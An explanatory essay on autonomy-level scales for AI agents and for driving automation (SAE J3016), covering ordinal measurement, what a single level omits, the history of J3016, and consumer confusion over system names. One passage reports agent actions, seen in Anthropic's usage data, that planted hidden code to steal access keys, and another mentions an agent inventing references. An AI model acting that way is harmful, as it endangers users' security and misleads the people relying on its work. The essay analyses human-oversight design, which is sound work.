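# The Case for Simple Autonomy Levels, and What Their Lost Detail Costs

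## What is an autonomy level, and what does it leave out?

An autonomy level is a number on a short scale of how far a system acts without a person's involvement. The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in a document called J3016. The idea is older. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank made for operating undersea equipment remotely. Several groups have written scales for AI agents in the past few years, so "L4" can now describe office software as well as a car.

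Every autonomy scale reduces a system with many properties to a single digit, which leaves out some of what a buyer, an engineer or a regulator might want to know. Defenders of the scales reply that a short list everybody can use is worth more than the lost detail. Whether they are right depends on what the digit means and what it leaves out.

### Agents, users and autonomy

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace the concept through cybernetics, software engineering, philosophy and several other fields, but do not endorse a single definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Measuring AI Agent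 Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) define agents as systems that can achieve complex goals autonomously. This definition is awkward for rating autonomy from low to high, because a system at the low end would hardly count as an agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. The agent's user is whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI agent. Autonomy is the extent to which the developers have designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement.

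Because the definition says "designed," it treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, and an agent's autonomy need not match its capability (how well it performs on tests). A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a fairly weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely enough to cover software, and in practice an agent's agency depends heavily on its tools.

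### What an ordinal number permits

Autonomy levels form an ordinal scale, whose values are ordered but have no fixed distance between them. The psychologist Stevens (1946) set out this idea in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, as part of a classification of scales that scientists still use. One of his examples is mineral hardness, which is usually rated from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that neither the differences between these numbers nor their ratios have any empirical significance. The ratings show only that a mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4. Similarly, an L4 agent is more autonomous than an L2 agent, but that doesn't make it twice as autonomous.

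Stevens tests what one may do with such numbers by relabelling them. Any relabelling that keeps the order leaves an ordinal scale as good as it was, so a conclusion that changes under relabelling depends on the labels rather than the data. Averages fail this test. Suppose one company runs three agents, all at level 4, while a rival runs three at levels 5, 4 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3.33, so the rival's agents look less autonomous. If levels 1 to 5 are renamed 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, the averages become 100 and 101, and the rival's agents look more autonomous. (The figures come from *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, which applies them to the ratings of two groups.) The median, or middle value, passes the test. The two companies tie at 4 before the change and at 100 after it.

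Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results, even though it breaks his own rule, and wrote that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. *On Measurement Scales* goes further and argues that the standard view may make researchers too cautious. An average autonomy level can therefore sometimes be useful, but whoever publishes one should give readers some reason to think the steps are similar in size.

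Thresholds need no such reason, because they use only the order of the levels. "L4 or above" picks out the same agents even if someone renumbers the levels without reordering them. Staufer and colleagues admit a product to their index only if it is at least L2 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. A legislator could likewise set a bright line, meaning a legal boundary that an official can apply without case-by-case judgement, such as a rule that agents at L4 and above need a licence.

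### Five roles for the user

The autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues is a good example because others have adopted it. ARC uses its five levels, as does the index by Staufer and colleagues, which shares an author with the scale. The scale is based only on the user's role while the agent works.

| Level | The user's role | Control the agent must offer | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
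| L1 | Operator: plans and directs the work | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Either side can hand over control; both see progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant: supplies expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
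| L4 | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| L5 | Observer: watches | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The level names are easy to misread. They describe the user's role, so at L3 the human is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) uses two of the same words for the AI's role, in the opposite order, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows by listing the scales side by side. OpenAI's product Operator belongs at L2, one level above the one where the user is an operator.

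To show that the levels are a matter of design, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, keeping its model, tools, computer and the user's request the same. The agent runs on a model that can navigate a computer's screen. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary desktop computer with its user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

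At L1 the user breaks the question into parts and does the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, offers a one-click summary when the user reads a report, and offers code completions when the user starts to chart data. It could probably also draw up a research plan, but the design leaves planning to the user.

The L2 version first drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The agent then reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent gets stuck repeating a search or starts inventing references, the user can take over its work immediately.

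At L3, the user may not be able to take over from the agent. The agent plans and carries out most of the research, and the user influences it through comments. A user who wants to see the research questions before any data analysis has to say so, and the agent then regenerates its plan without the analysis. The agent also asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes to earlier work.

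At L4 the agent shows its plan but does not ask for feedback on it. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that require approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then chooses its own datasets and contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a key to an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis so that it doesn't need the tool. Before compiling the report, it proposes a format (casual, with bullet points) and waits for the user to approve it, where an L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

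The L5 agent takes the request and returns a finished report with code and figures. When it hits an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or works around it. The user can only read the activity log or switch everything off.

The last step on the scale, from L4 to L5, can be small or large depending on how approval works. Feng and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent would pass, while an L4 agent would fail because it stops to ask permission. They argue that if permission is a single click, the two agents pose similar risks. The difference is much larger when the approver reads each request and sometimes refuses, but both situations get the same two levels on the scale. Feng and colleagues themselves list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of L4.

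One proposed procedure for assigning a level to a finished agent has testers first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a user begins to help, at first only by approving and rejecting, then with advice, then more closely, until the agent reaches that rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Unless the design forces the agent to stop and wait, a strong model will complete easy tasks alone and be rated L5, while a weaker model behind the same interface will be rated lower. The level therefore depends partly on how hard the test tasks were.

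### The calculator and the toolbox

Two imaginary agents described by Feng and colleagues illustrate what an autonomy level omits. One can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing many calculations without supervision. The other has many tools but deliberately asks its user for feedback before continuing. The calculator agent has low agency and high autonomy, so it sits higher on the scale than the other agent, which has more agency but less autonomy.

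They draw this contrast to show that developers and regulators have two separate controls. They do not say which agent is more dangerous, but the calculator agent can be the safer of the two even though it has the higher level. An agent's danger depends on how much damage its actions can do and how likely a bad action is to go through. The user's role mainly affects that likelihood, while the tools largely determine the damage. An agent with only a calculator can do little worse than return a wrong sum. One that can browse, run code and change files can delete data or leak a password, and it may do so between two requests for feedback or just after a tired user has approved the wrong thing. The calculator agent is not always safer, though, because a wrong sum matters a good deal if someone uses it to set a drug dose.

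Real deployments show the same pattern. Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents built on its models, had Claude rate each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored only 2.9 for autonomy but 4.8 for risk. A group of actions that planted hidden code to steal access keys had the same autonomy score as the health checks, 8.0, but a risk score of 6.0.

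These numbers deserve some suspicion because a model produced the ratings, Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones (it believes many of the thefts were tests), and the averages assume that the steps from 1 to 10 are roughly equal. The groups do show that knowing the level of autonomy is not always enough to judge the risk. But Anthropic published them because they were extreme, so they don't show how often autonomy and risk diverge.

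Besides tools, an autonomy level leaves out the agent's surroundings and the identity of its user. Feng and colleagues think an L5 agent may be justifiable inside a sealed simulation, but that doesn't mean the same agent would be justifiable on the open internet. Because one agent can be the user of another, an L4 agent's approver may be software, with no person involved in the decision. A single product can also have more than one level. According to MIT's *The AI Agent Index*, the website of the survey by Staufer and colleagues, business agents operate at Level 1–2 while a customer is designing them and at Level 3–5 once deployed.

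The obvious remedy is to rate several properties separately. An *axis* is one separately rated property of a system, such as its autonomy, its generality or the harm its actions can do, and a *profile* gives a separate rating on each of several axes. Staufer and colleagues come close to this when choosing products for their index. They judge an agent's autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, its power to change its environment, and its generality, and a product has to pass on all four. The calculator agent would pass on autonomy and fail on at least the last two, which describes it fairly and in more detail than a single level could.

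People who prefer a single number to a longer profile have four arguments for accepting the loss of detail. A short scale gives engineers, users and regulators a shared vocabulary, so they can discuss a system without describing it from scratch. Lawmakers can use a level as a legal threshold, so companies and officials know in advance which rules apply. In marketing, one number is a clear claim that buyers can remember and compare across products. Finally, there is a precedent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* argues that the driving levels demonstrate that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field.

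## How did the driving levels become a common language?

The argument from precedent relies on the assumption that the driving levels helped engineers, lawyers and officials understand one another. All three groups certainly use the scale, but it is harder to tell whether J3016 created their agreement or recorded one that already existed, which matters to anyone hoping to repeat its success with another technology.

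### Two older scales

SAE formed a committee on automated road driving in 2011. The committee soon decided that engineers, legislators and regulators needed common definitions, and set up a task force to write them. Its chair, Barbara Wendling, explains in Gardner Web's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* that the existing words were vague or misleading. "Self-driving" could describe a car with nobody on board, a car whose driver was not controlling it at the time, or a car that did some of the driving some of the time. "Autonomous" meant self-sufficient to a roboticist and self-governing to a lawyer, and Wendling did not want future cars to be autonomous in either sense.

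NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, published its levels in May 2013, and BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, followed in July. The task force published J3016 in January 2014. According to its second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the task force studied both earlier documents, talked to both organisations and largely adopted the German levels. It added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names to fit, and defined supporting terms.

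SAE objected that NHTSA had written its levels as guidance for states considering legislation, in loose terms that mixed descriptions with recommendations. It also objected that NHTSA rated whole vehicles and counted anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control as automation. This account comes from SAE, whose levels prevailed, but the last two objections are sound. A car that can park itself but cannot drive itself on a motorway has no single level, and a person using anti-lock brakes is still driving the car.

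SAE's levels replaced their rivals within a few years. The international carmakers' federation, OICA, took up the BASt levels, aligned their English wording with J3016 and added the sixth level. NHTSA also switched to SAE's definitions, as did the United Nations, according to Wendling. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. In 2016 SAE still spent several paragraphs on the faults of NHTSA's levels, but by 2021 it had cut those paragraphs and kept only the acknowledgement to BASt.

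### Four editions

In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report* describes the 2014 edition as an "information report" that SAE sold. The 2016 edition kept every level's name, number and function. Its main changes were to distinguish Levels 0 to 2 more clearly, explain more fully what the scale does not cover, and replace "driving modes" with a better term, "operational design domain", for the conditions in which a system is designed to work.

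SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2018) added more terms, including "driver support feature" for anything at Level 1 or 2, and longer explanations of points that readers often misunderstood. SAE left open how to treat a vehicle with nobody at the wheel but a person on call elsewhere, and passed the question to a joint group it formed that year with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

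SAE International published the joint group's work as *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2021), which uses less North American jargon and separates remote driving from remote assistance. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically the same document under another number.

No later edition has replaced the 2021 ISO text. In September 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed it as current, though under review. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

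### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE first defines the task it is rating, which it calls the "dynamic driving task". This covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave.

A feature's level depends first on whether it steers or controls speed continuously, and whether it does both at once. It then depends on whether the feature also watches the road and responds to what happens there. If it does, the level depends on who is responsible for the fallback when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain, and finally on whether that domain has limits.

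| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

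Lane-keeping systems differ in whether they take over part of the driving. Some only nudge the car back when it drifts towards the line. SAE excludes these from its scale because a momentary correction does not relieve the driver of any part of the task. A driver with nothing else switched on is therefore at Level 0. Other systems steer continuously to keep the car in the centre of its lane, which is Level 1. If the driver also turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a steady distance from the car ahead, the car controls both its steering and its speed. This is Level 2, and the driver must still watch the road.

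A traffic-jam system does all the driving on a motorway while the traffic is dense. It watches the road itself, which puts it above Level 2. If it reaches a crash it cannot get past, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers around the wreckage. Because the design relies on that person, the system is at Level 3. The user can stop supervising while it drives but must stay awake. A system designed to bring the car to a safe stop by itself whenever necessary would be at Level 4, even in the same jam at the same speed. Doing so only some of the time is not enough. In an interview that SAE International published after the 2021 revision, Wendling gives the example of a car that remains at Level 3 because, although it can pull over onto a free shoulder, it would be stuck on a bridge without one.

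A robotaxi carries passengers within a fixed part of a city. If something fails, the taxi turns on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for help, and nobody on board has to do anything. It is Level 4 rather than Level 5 because it works only inside that area.

The rating can still depend on something the passengers never see. Wendling imagines a double-parked vehicle blocking the lane, so that the taxi can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The taxi is at Level 3 if someone in the control room steers it around the vehicle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself.

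### Roles, not amounts

The most important boundaries mark changes in what a person has to do. At Level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road, and at Level 4 they no longer have to be ready to take over. Wendling says the committee wanted the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to be especially sharp. SAE therefore rejects fractional levels such as 2.5, and she rejects the industry's "Level 2+" for the same reason.

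The boundaries between Levels 1 and 2 and between Levels 4 and 5 fit this account less well. SAE lists the same duties for the driver at Levels 1 and 2, although the driver does less by hand at Level 2. At Levels 4 and 5 the system does all the driving while it is on, and only the operational design domain differs. SAE defends the distinction between Levels 4 and 5 by pointing out that only a Level 5 car would take a non-driver everywhere a driver can go in a conventional car.

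Reading the levels as amounts of automation or grades of technical difficulty leads to mistakes. SAE points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than one of these shuttles.

SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level based on the roles it designed the feature for. A Level 5 system stays at Level 5 when it encounters a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Feng and colleagues instead describe a procedure for AI agents that derives the level from how much help an agent needs on test tasks. SAE's rule better separates the level from capability, but outsiders must rely on the manufacturer's account of its own design.

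The level also applies to a feature in use, rather than to a vehicle. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 valet parking, and it is at Level 0 when all of them are off. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be wrong for most of its journeys. SAE recommends phrases such as "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system) when a feature is available, and "ADS-operated" when it is on. These phrases are accurate, but they lack the brevity that people value in a number.

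### Why the scale spread

The driving levels probably became a common language partly because driving on public roads has a short list of parts that every driver knows. People who disagree about the technology can still agree on who is steering. An office agent's work has no such standard list of parts.

SAE also published early. According to Wendling, the most advanced cars on sale were still at Level 2 even after the 2016 edition, so few manufacturers probably had a Level 3 or Level 4 product whose existing description they wanted to protect. NHTSA and BASt had both published before SAE, but SAE benefited from adopting most of BASt's scale, which gave BASt little reason to resist.

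Free access may have helped the levels spread later. From 2016 SAE let anyone download the standard for free, which Wendling presented as a way to encourage legislatures to adopt the definitions. George Nicols, a standards engineer at Toyota, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that free release is "extremely rare" for an SAE standard. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for its version. But free copies cannot explain the early spread, because the carmakers' federation had already aligned its levels with SAE's when the 2016 edition came out.

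SAE also kept the document up to date. SAE Update (2022) counts four versions since 2014 and describes "near constant iteration." Despite the revisions, someone who had learned the levels in 2014 could still use them in 2016. Wendling compares J3016 to a constitution that stays general while other committees write detailed definitions for system architecture, testing and manoeuvres. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) trace how J3016's scope grew from technical terms to human roles, and later to fleets and remote assistance centres. They argue that J3016 helped driving automation develop by letting people in the field record what they had learned.

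Officials gave companies another reason to use the scale, because firms that deal with a government department have to know the levels if its policy is written in terms of them. Some legislatures have since put levels into statutes. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, listed J3016 as a normative reference for one of its draft recommendations and described the definitions as essential to the draft. In Europe, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an online dictionary of automated driving, gives SAE's definition of the term under the heading "Current consensus."

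These records all show that the scale was adopted. In *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), SAE International claims that J3016 is the industry's most-cited reference for what automated vehicles can do. This too is evidence of adoption, and SAE has an interest in making the claim. Evidence that the scale caused agreement might instead show engineers and lawyers classifying the same features differently before they learned the definitions and alike afterwards. Eley and colleagues argue that J3016 had an influence, but the history of a single field offers no comparison with what would have happened without it.

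Some of the agreement clearly predated J3016. SAE set out to follow existing industry practice and to change earlier work only where necessary, and BASt had already drawn most of the distinctions. But NHTSA gave up its own scale, and ISO joined SAE when it could have written a competing one. These decisions are better evidence of J3016's influence than citation counts. Yet Wendling says ISO joined so that the industry could "finally get on the same page," which suggests that it had not yet done so after several years of J3016. The evidence supports the conclusion that J3016 helped stop rival scales from dividing the field, but it does not show that everyone who uses "Level 3" means the same thing by it.

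### A convention and its critics

Wendling concedes that J3016 has been controversial from the start. She defends it as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and says that without it people "couldn't even be having these arguments." This defence has some merit. A critic who complains that Level 4 covers both an airport shuttle and a city taxi needs a way to describe the difference, and SAE added the obvious term, operational design domain, to J3016 in 2016.

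But her defence shows only that the field needed some common terms, and NHTSA's levels would also have given people something to argue about. Her defence also supports SAE's definitions better than its numbers. "Level 4" alone doesn't specify where the robotaxi works, but an engineer can describe the taxi precisely without the number by using terms such as "fallback" and "operational design domain".

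Experts' main criticism is that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes them look like a path of progress, with Level 3 as a stage on the way to Level 4 and Level 5 as the destination. The definitions don't require this progression, and a company can build a Level 4 taxi without ever selling a Level 3 car. SAE replies in the 2021 edition that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal." In SAE's view, the numbers are only names, like those on footballers' shirts, and don't indicate merit, sophistication or the order in which products will arrive.

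This reply goes too far. Two footballers can swap numbers without losing any information, but if SAE swapped the labels 2 and 4, its phrase "Levels 3 to 5," which it uses for systems that do all the driving, would include a system that needs constant supervision. The order of the levels therefore carries information. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, the report of an industry consortium whose research fed into the 2016 revision, treats each higher level as including the functions of those below it and reducing the driver's role. SAE's leaflet *Automated Driving* promoted the first edition by advertising its "step-wise progression through the levels." It would be more accurate to call the levels ordinal in how much they require of the driver, but not in quality or technical difficulty.

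The critics also complain that the number hides the operational design domain, and SAE largely agrees. In the 2021 edition, it explains that what a system does and the conditions in which it does it are independent, and that its taxonomy "collapses these two axes" for simplicity. Adaptive cruise control is at Level 1 whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at any speed. The missing information can matter more than the level. A shuttle on an enclosed track and a taxi in city traffic are both at Level 4, but a passenger, an insurer or a mayor would have very different questions about them.

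SAE, which wrote the scale, does not consider the level enough by itself, even for cars. It states that an accurate description of any feature at Levels 1 to 4 must include both the level and the operational design domain, a pair it calls a "usage specification." The domain takes more work to describe, because it can involve road types, weather, lighting, geography and even lane markings. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes a separate ISO project to set out the minimum attributes that a domain description should cover.

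## Do levels tell drivers and buyers what a product does?

An engineer can look up the definition of "Level 3", while a driver is more likely to learn about the technology from a product name, a salesperson or a headline. But if the levels are a shared vocabulary for users as well as engineers, a driver should be able to tell from a level whether to watch the road.

Drivers come across the levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, combined a workshop of seven European experts with a document review and found that carmakers and journalists used levels to describe new cars. Salespeople can use them too. But the owner's manuals for six Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise, gave only the brand names. Kim and colleagues suggest that carmakers leave the levels out because a manual is essentially a legal document. A buyer may therefore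 hear "Level 2" in the showroom but not find it in the manual.

### How many kinds of automation people tell apart

In J.D. Power's *2022 U.S. Mobility Confidence Index (MCI) Study* (2022), 4,000 American vehicle owners read descriptions of different kinds of automation and chose the best term for each from a list. For the description of Level 2, the most popular choices were "assisted driving" (22%), "driver assistance" (17%) and "semi-autonomous" (10%). The same three terms were the most popular for Level 3, at 16%, 14% and 14% respectively. Owners favored different terms only for the description of a car that needs no driver, where the most popular choice was "full self-driving" (20%).

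These answers show that people lack separate words for Levels 2 and 3, though they may still be able to tell them apart. Both descriptions stated what the driver had to do, so an owner could have understood each one and still called it "assisted driving". But that owner would not know which level a salesperson meant by "assisted driving".

The survey's most striking figure, that 65% of owners could not correctly define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle", deserves less weight. J.D. Power reports almost the same share a year earlier. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), a Streetsblog opinion piece about the 2021 survey, called the request for a definition "a nonsense question" and accused the survey's designers of misunderstanding J3016. The designers had accepted only answers that matched Levels 4 and 5, although a Level 3 system also does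 all the driving while it is on.

Two studies from the Technical University of Munich looked more directly at how many categories people use. In *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective* (2020), 247 people rated how automated each of 20 driving functions was. A statistical analysis grouped the functions whose ratings rose and fell together, which produced three groups, compared with the six levels in J3016. The result depends partly on which 20 functions the researchers chose, but the second study used a different method and also found three.

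In *Constructing a mental model of automation levels* (2020), 25 people sorted cards about driving automation into categories of their own. One category held functions that don't control steering or speed, and another held cars that drive with nobody at the wheel. Everything that steers or controls speed while a driver is present went into a single category between them, which the researchers named "Assisted to Automated Driving". That category includes both systems that need constant supervision and systems that don't, so the participants drew no boundary between Levels 2 and 3, where SAE wanted an especially sharp one.

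In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested whether people would do better with the definitions in front of them, using a 2018 survey for MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports. Of the 292 respondents, 111 read SAE's terms and definitions for the six levels, and 181 read a plainer set. For each level, respondents ticked which of four tasks they would have to do themselves: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the environment, and respond in an emergency. They scored a point for each box they correctly ticked or left blank. The average was an unimpressive 2.77 out of 4, compared with 2 for random guessing. People did best at the two ends of the scale.

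The plainer wording produced significantly better scores than SAE's for two of the six levels and significantly worse scores for two others. "Assisted Driving" scored better than SAE's "Driver Assistance", but readers of the plain definition of "Conditional Self-Driving" averaged only 1.62, lower than readers of SAE's dense definition of Level 4. Under the plain definition, the car does all the driving in "a limited set of use conditions", so some readers may have ticked the things they would do the rest of the time. The respondents were also older than most drivers, averaging over 60. Still, the results suggest that SAE's technical wording was not the only cause of the confusion.

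### When to watch the road

Drivers do much better when somebody explains a particular system to them. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) took 20 drivers out in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco for about 90 minutes each. Their Volvo appeared to drive itself, but a person hidden in the back controlled it with a second steering wheel and pedals. The car had a Level 2 mode, available at any time, and a Level 4 mode for congested traffic. The researchers explained twice beforehand who was responsible in each mode.

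After the drive, all participants understood that they had to pay attention in the Level 2 mode and could do other things in the Level 4 mode. They were less sure who was in control at Level 2. Several thought they were sharing control with the car, and one found it "kind of ambiguous" how much responsibility the system would take. Some also wrongly believed that the Level 4 mode could detect traffic lights and signs.

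Others mixed up where the two modes worked and described the traffic-jam system as the better one for cruising. Knowing the level would not have helped them, because a level does not specify the operational design domain. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers do not think in levels. The participants talked about when they could use a system, what the car would do and what they had to do themselves.

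The study is small, and its lead author worked for Volvo. It also compared two modes that are far apart. Novakazi and colleagues expect drivers to be more confused by a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, the two levels that J.D. Power's respondents described in the same words.

### What a name can do

Most buyers learn a system's name before anything else about it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) measured the effect of the name alone. Teoh's employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone. Each driver heard two of five names for Level 2 systems, without the make of car or any description, and said which activities they thought would be safe while the system was on.

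In a survey reported in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), a larger share of people called each activity safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system name. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

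Harms and colleagues found a similar effect in Europe in 2021. As Kim and colleagues report, drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" than when it contained "assist" or "assistant". The same research found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market.

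These surveys capture first impressions, but owners also learn about a system from other sources. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) therefore tested names together with training, in a real car. Its 90 participants, none of whom had driven with a Level 2 system before, all used the same Cadillac with its badges covered. One version of the training materials called the car's system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits, while the other called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do. Both versions contained the same essential safety information, but the AutonoDrive video showed the driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

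After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they always had to pay attention to the road and be ready to steer or brake. But the AutonoDrive group still expected too much of the car. In each of the eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane, this group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision. Many wrongly believed that the system responded to vehicles beside or behind the car. The group was also more willing to eat, hold a phone or drive faster than usual while using the system.

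After driving about 31 miles on a freeway, even the DriveAssist group were more confident in the system than before. The share who wrongly thought it would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Because the two versions differed in tone and pictures as well as name, the experiment does not show how much of the difference between the groups the name caused. It does resemble what buyers get from a carmaker, which presents the name and the sales pitch together.

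### Would "Level 2" have corrected the error?

None of these experiments paired a level with a misleading name, so any answer is an inference from the mistakes people made.

A stated level could have helped the people who thought they could nap with Autopilot on, because Level 2 requires constant supervision. But "Level 2" corrects this mistake only for people who already know the definition, and the surveys suggest that many don't. The instruction "You must watch the road at all times" would correct it without requiring that knowledge.

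Drivers could not have learned from the level whether to keep their hands on the wheel, the question on which the names in Teoh's survey made the most difference. Super Cruise and Autopilot, both in the survey, are Level 2 systems. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead, but Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature".

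Knowing the level would not have helped the AutonoDrive group much either. Nearly all of them already knew that the driver must keep watching, which is the only thing Level 2 specifies about the driver. They were wrong about how the system handles deer, tight curves and traffic behind them, which a Level 2 rating does not specify.

A level in a brochure also cannot show what the car is doing at a given moment. IIHS played 80 volunteers videos of the dashboard of a Mercedes that could steer and control its speed. Most of those without training struggled to notice when the automatic steering had become inactive. At that point the car is no longer providing Level 2 assistance, and the driver has to steer.

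### A definition to hold an advertisement against

The strongest argument for using levels in marketing is that others can check a claimed level even if buyers don't understand it. Few people who buy 18-carat gold could test it, but the number still protects them because somebody else can. Similarly, a regulator, a journalist or a rival company could compare an advertisement that promises Level 3 with the published definition. If the manual says the driver must always watch the road, the advertisement is wrong. A name such as "ProPilot" is much harder to prove false because nobody has defined it.

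Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, says in ETSC's *Hype around automated cars is dangerously confusing drivers says Euro NCAP* that some carmakers call their cars "self-driving" or "semi-autonomous" to gain a competitive edge. Rivals that do the same may be slow to object. Kim and colleagues cite a count in which four out of ten cars had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 feature.

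Critics have used the level definitions to show that a newspaper described a product wrongly, but not that the error mattered to its readers. When the New York Times described a Level 2 system as "self-driving", Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that includes SAE, called this a factual error. Ed Niedermeyer, PAVE's former communications director, told Mobility Engineering that, in reply, the editors said Americans did not understand the difference between driver assistance and autonomous driving and that the paper did not expect them to.

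Even people in the industry can get the levels wrong. In the same article, a manager at the parts supplier Hitachi Astemo says that a Level 4 car might hand control back when conditions become unsafe, so nobody can go in the back and sleep. He is describing Level 3, because a Level 4 system handles its own fallback. Anyone checking an advertisement against a level needs to read the document that defines the levels and, because manufacturers assign their own levels, to know what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

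The label "Level 2+" lets a company borrow the standard's authority without following its definitions. Kim and colleagues found the suppliers ZF and Mobileye promoting assisted-driving systems as "L2+". Other companies use half levels, according to Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars*. J3016 defines neither. A driver must supervise an L2+ system exactly as they would a Level 2 system, but the plus sign suggests that the car is nearly at Level 3.

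The companies do have a real difference to describe. When Singer and Jenness wrote, Autopilot could change lanes at the press of a button, while Super Cruise left lane changes to the driver. Wiggerich notes that Level 2 systems also vary in how much of the watching and responding they do, and sets out to categorize them for assessment. Buyers could learn something from such categories if they were defined, but J3016 doesn't define "Level 2+", so suppliers can use it to mean different things. At best, the scale makes it easy to object that a Level 2+ system is a Level 2 system.

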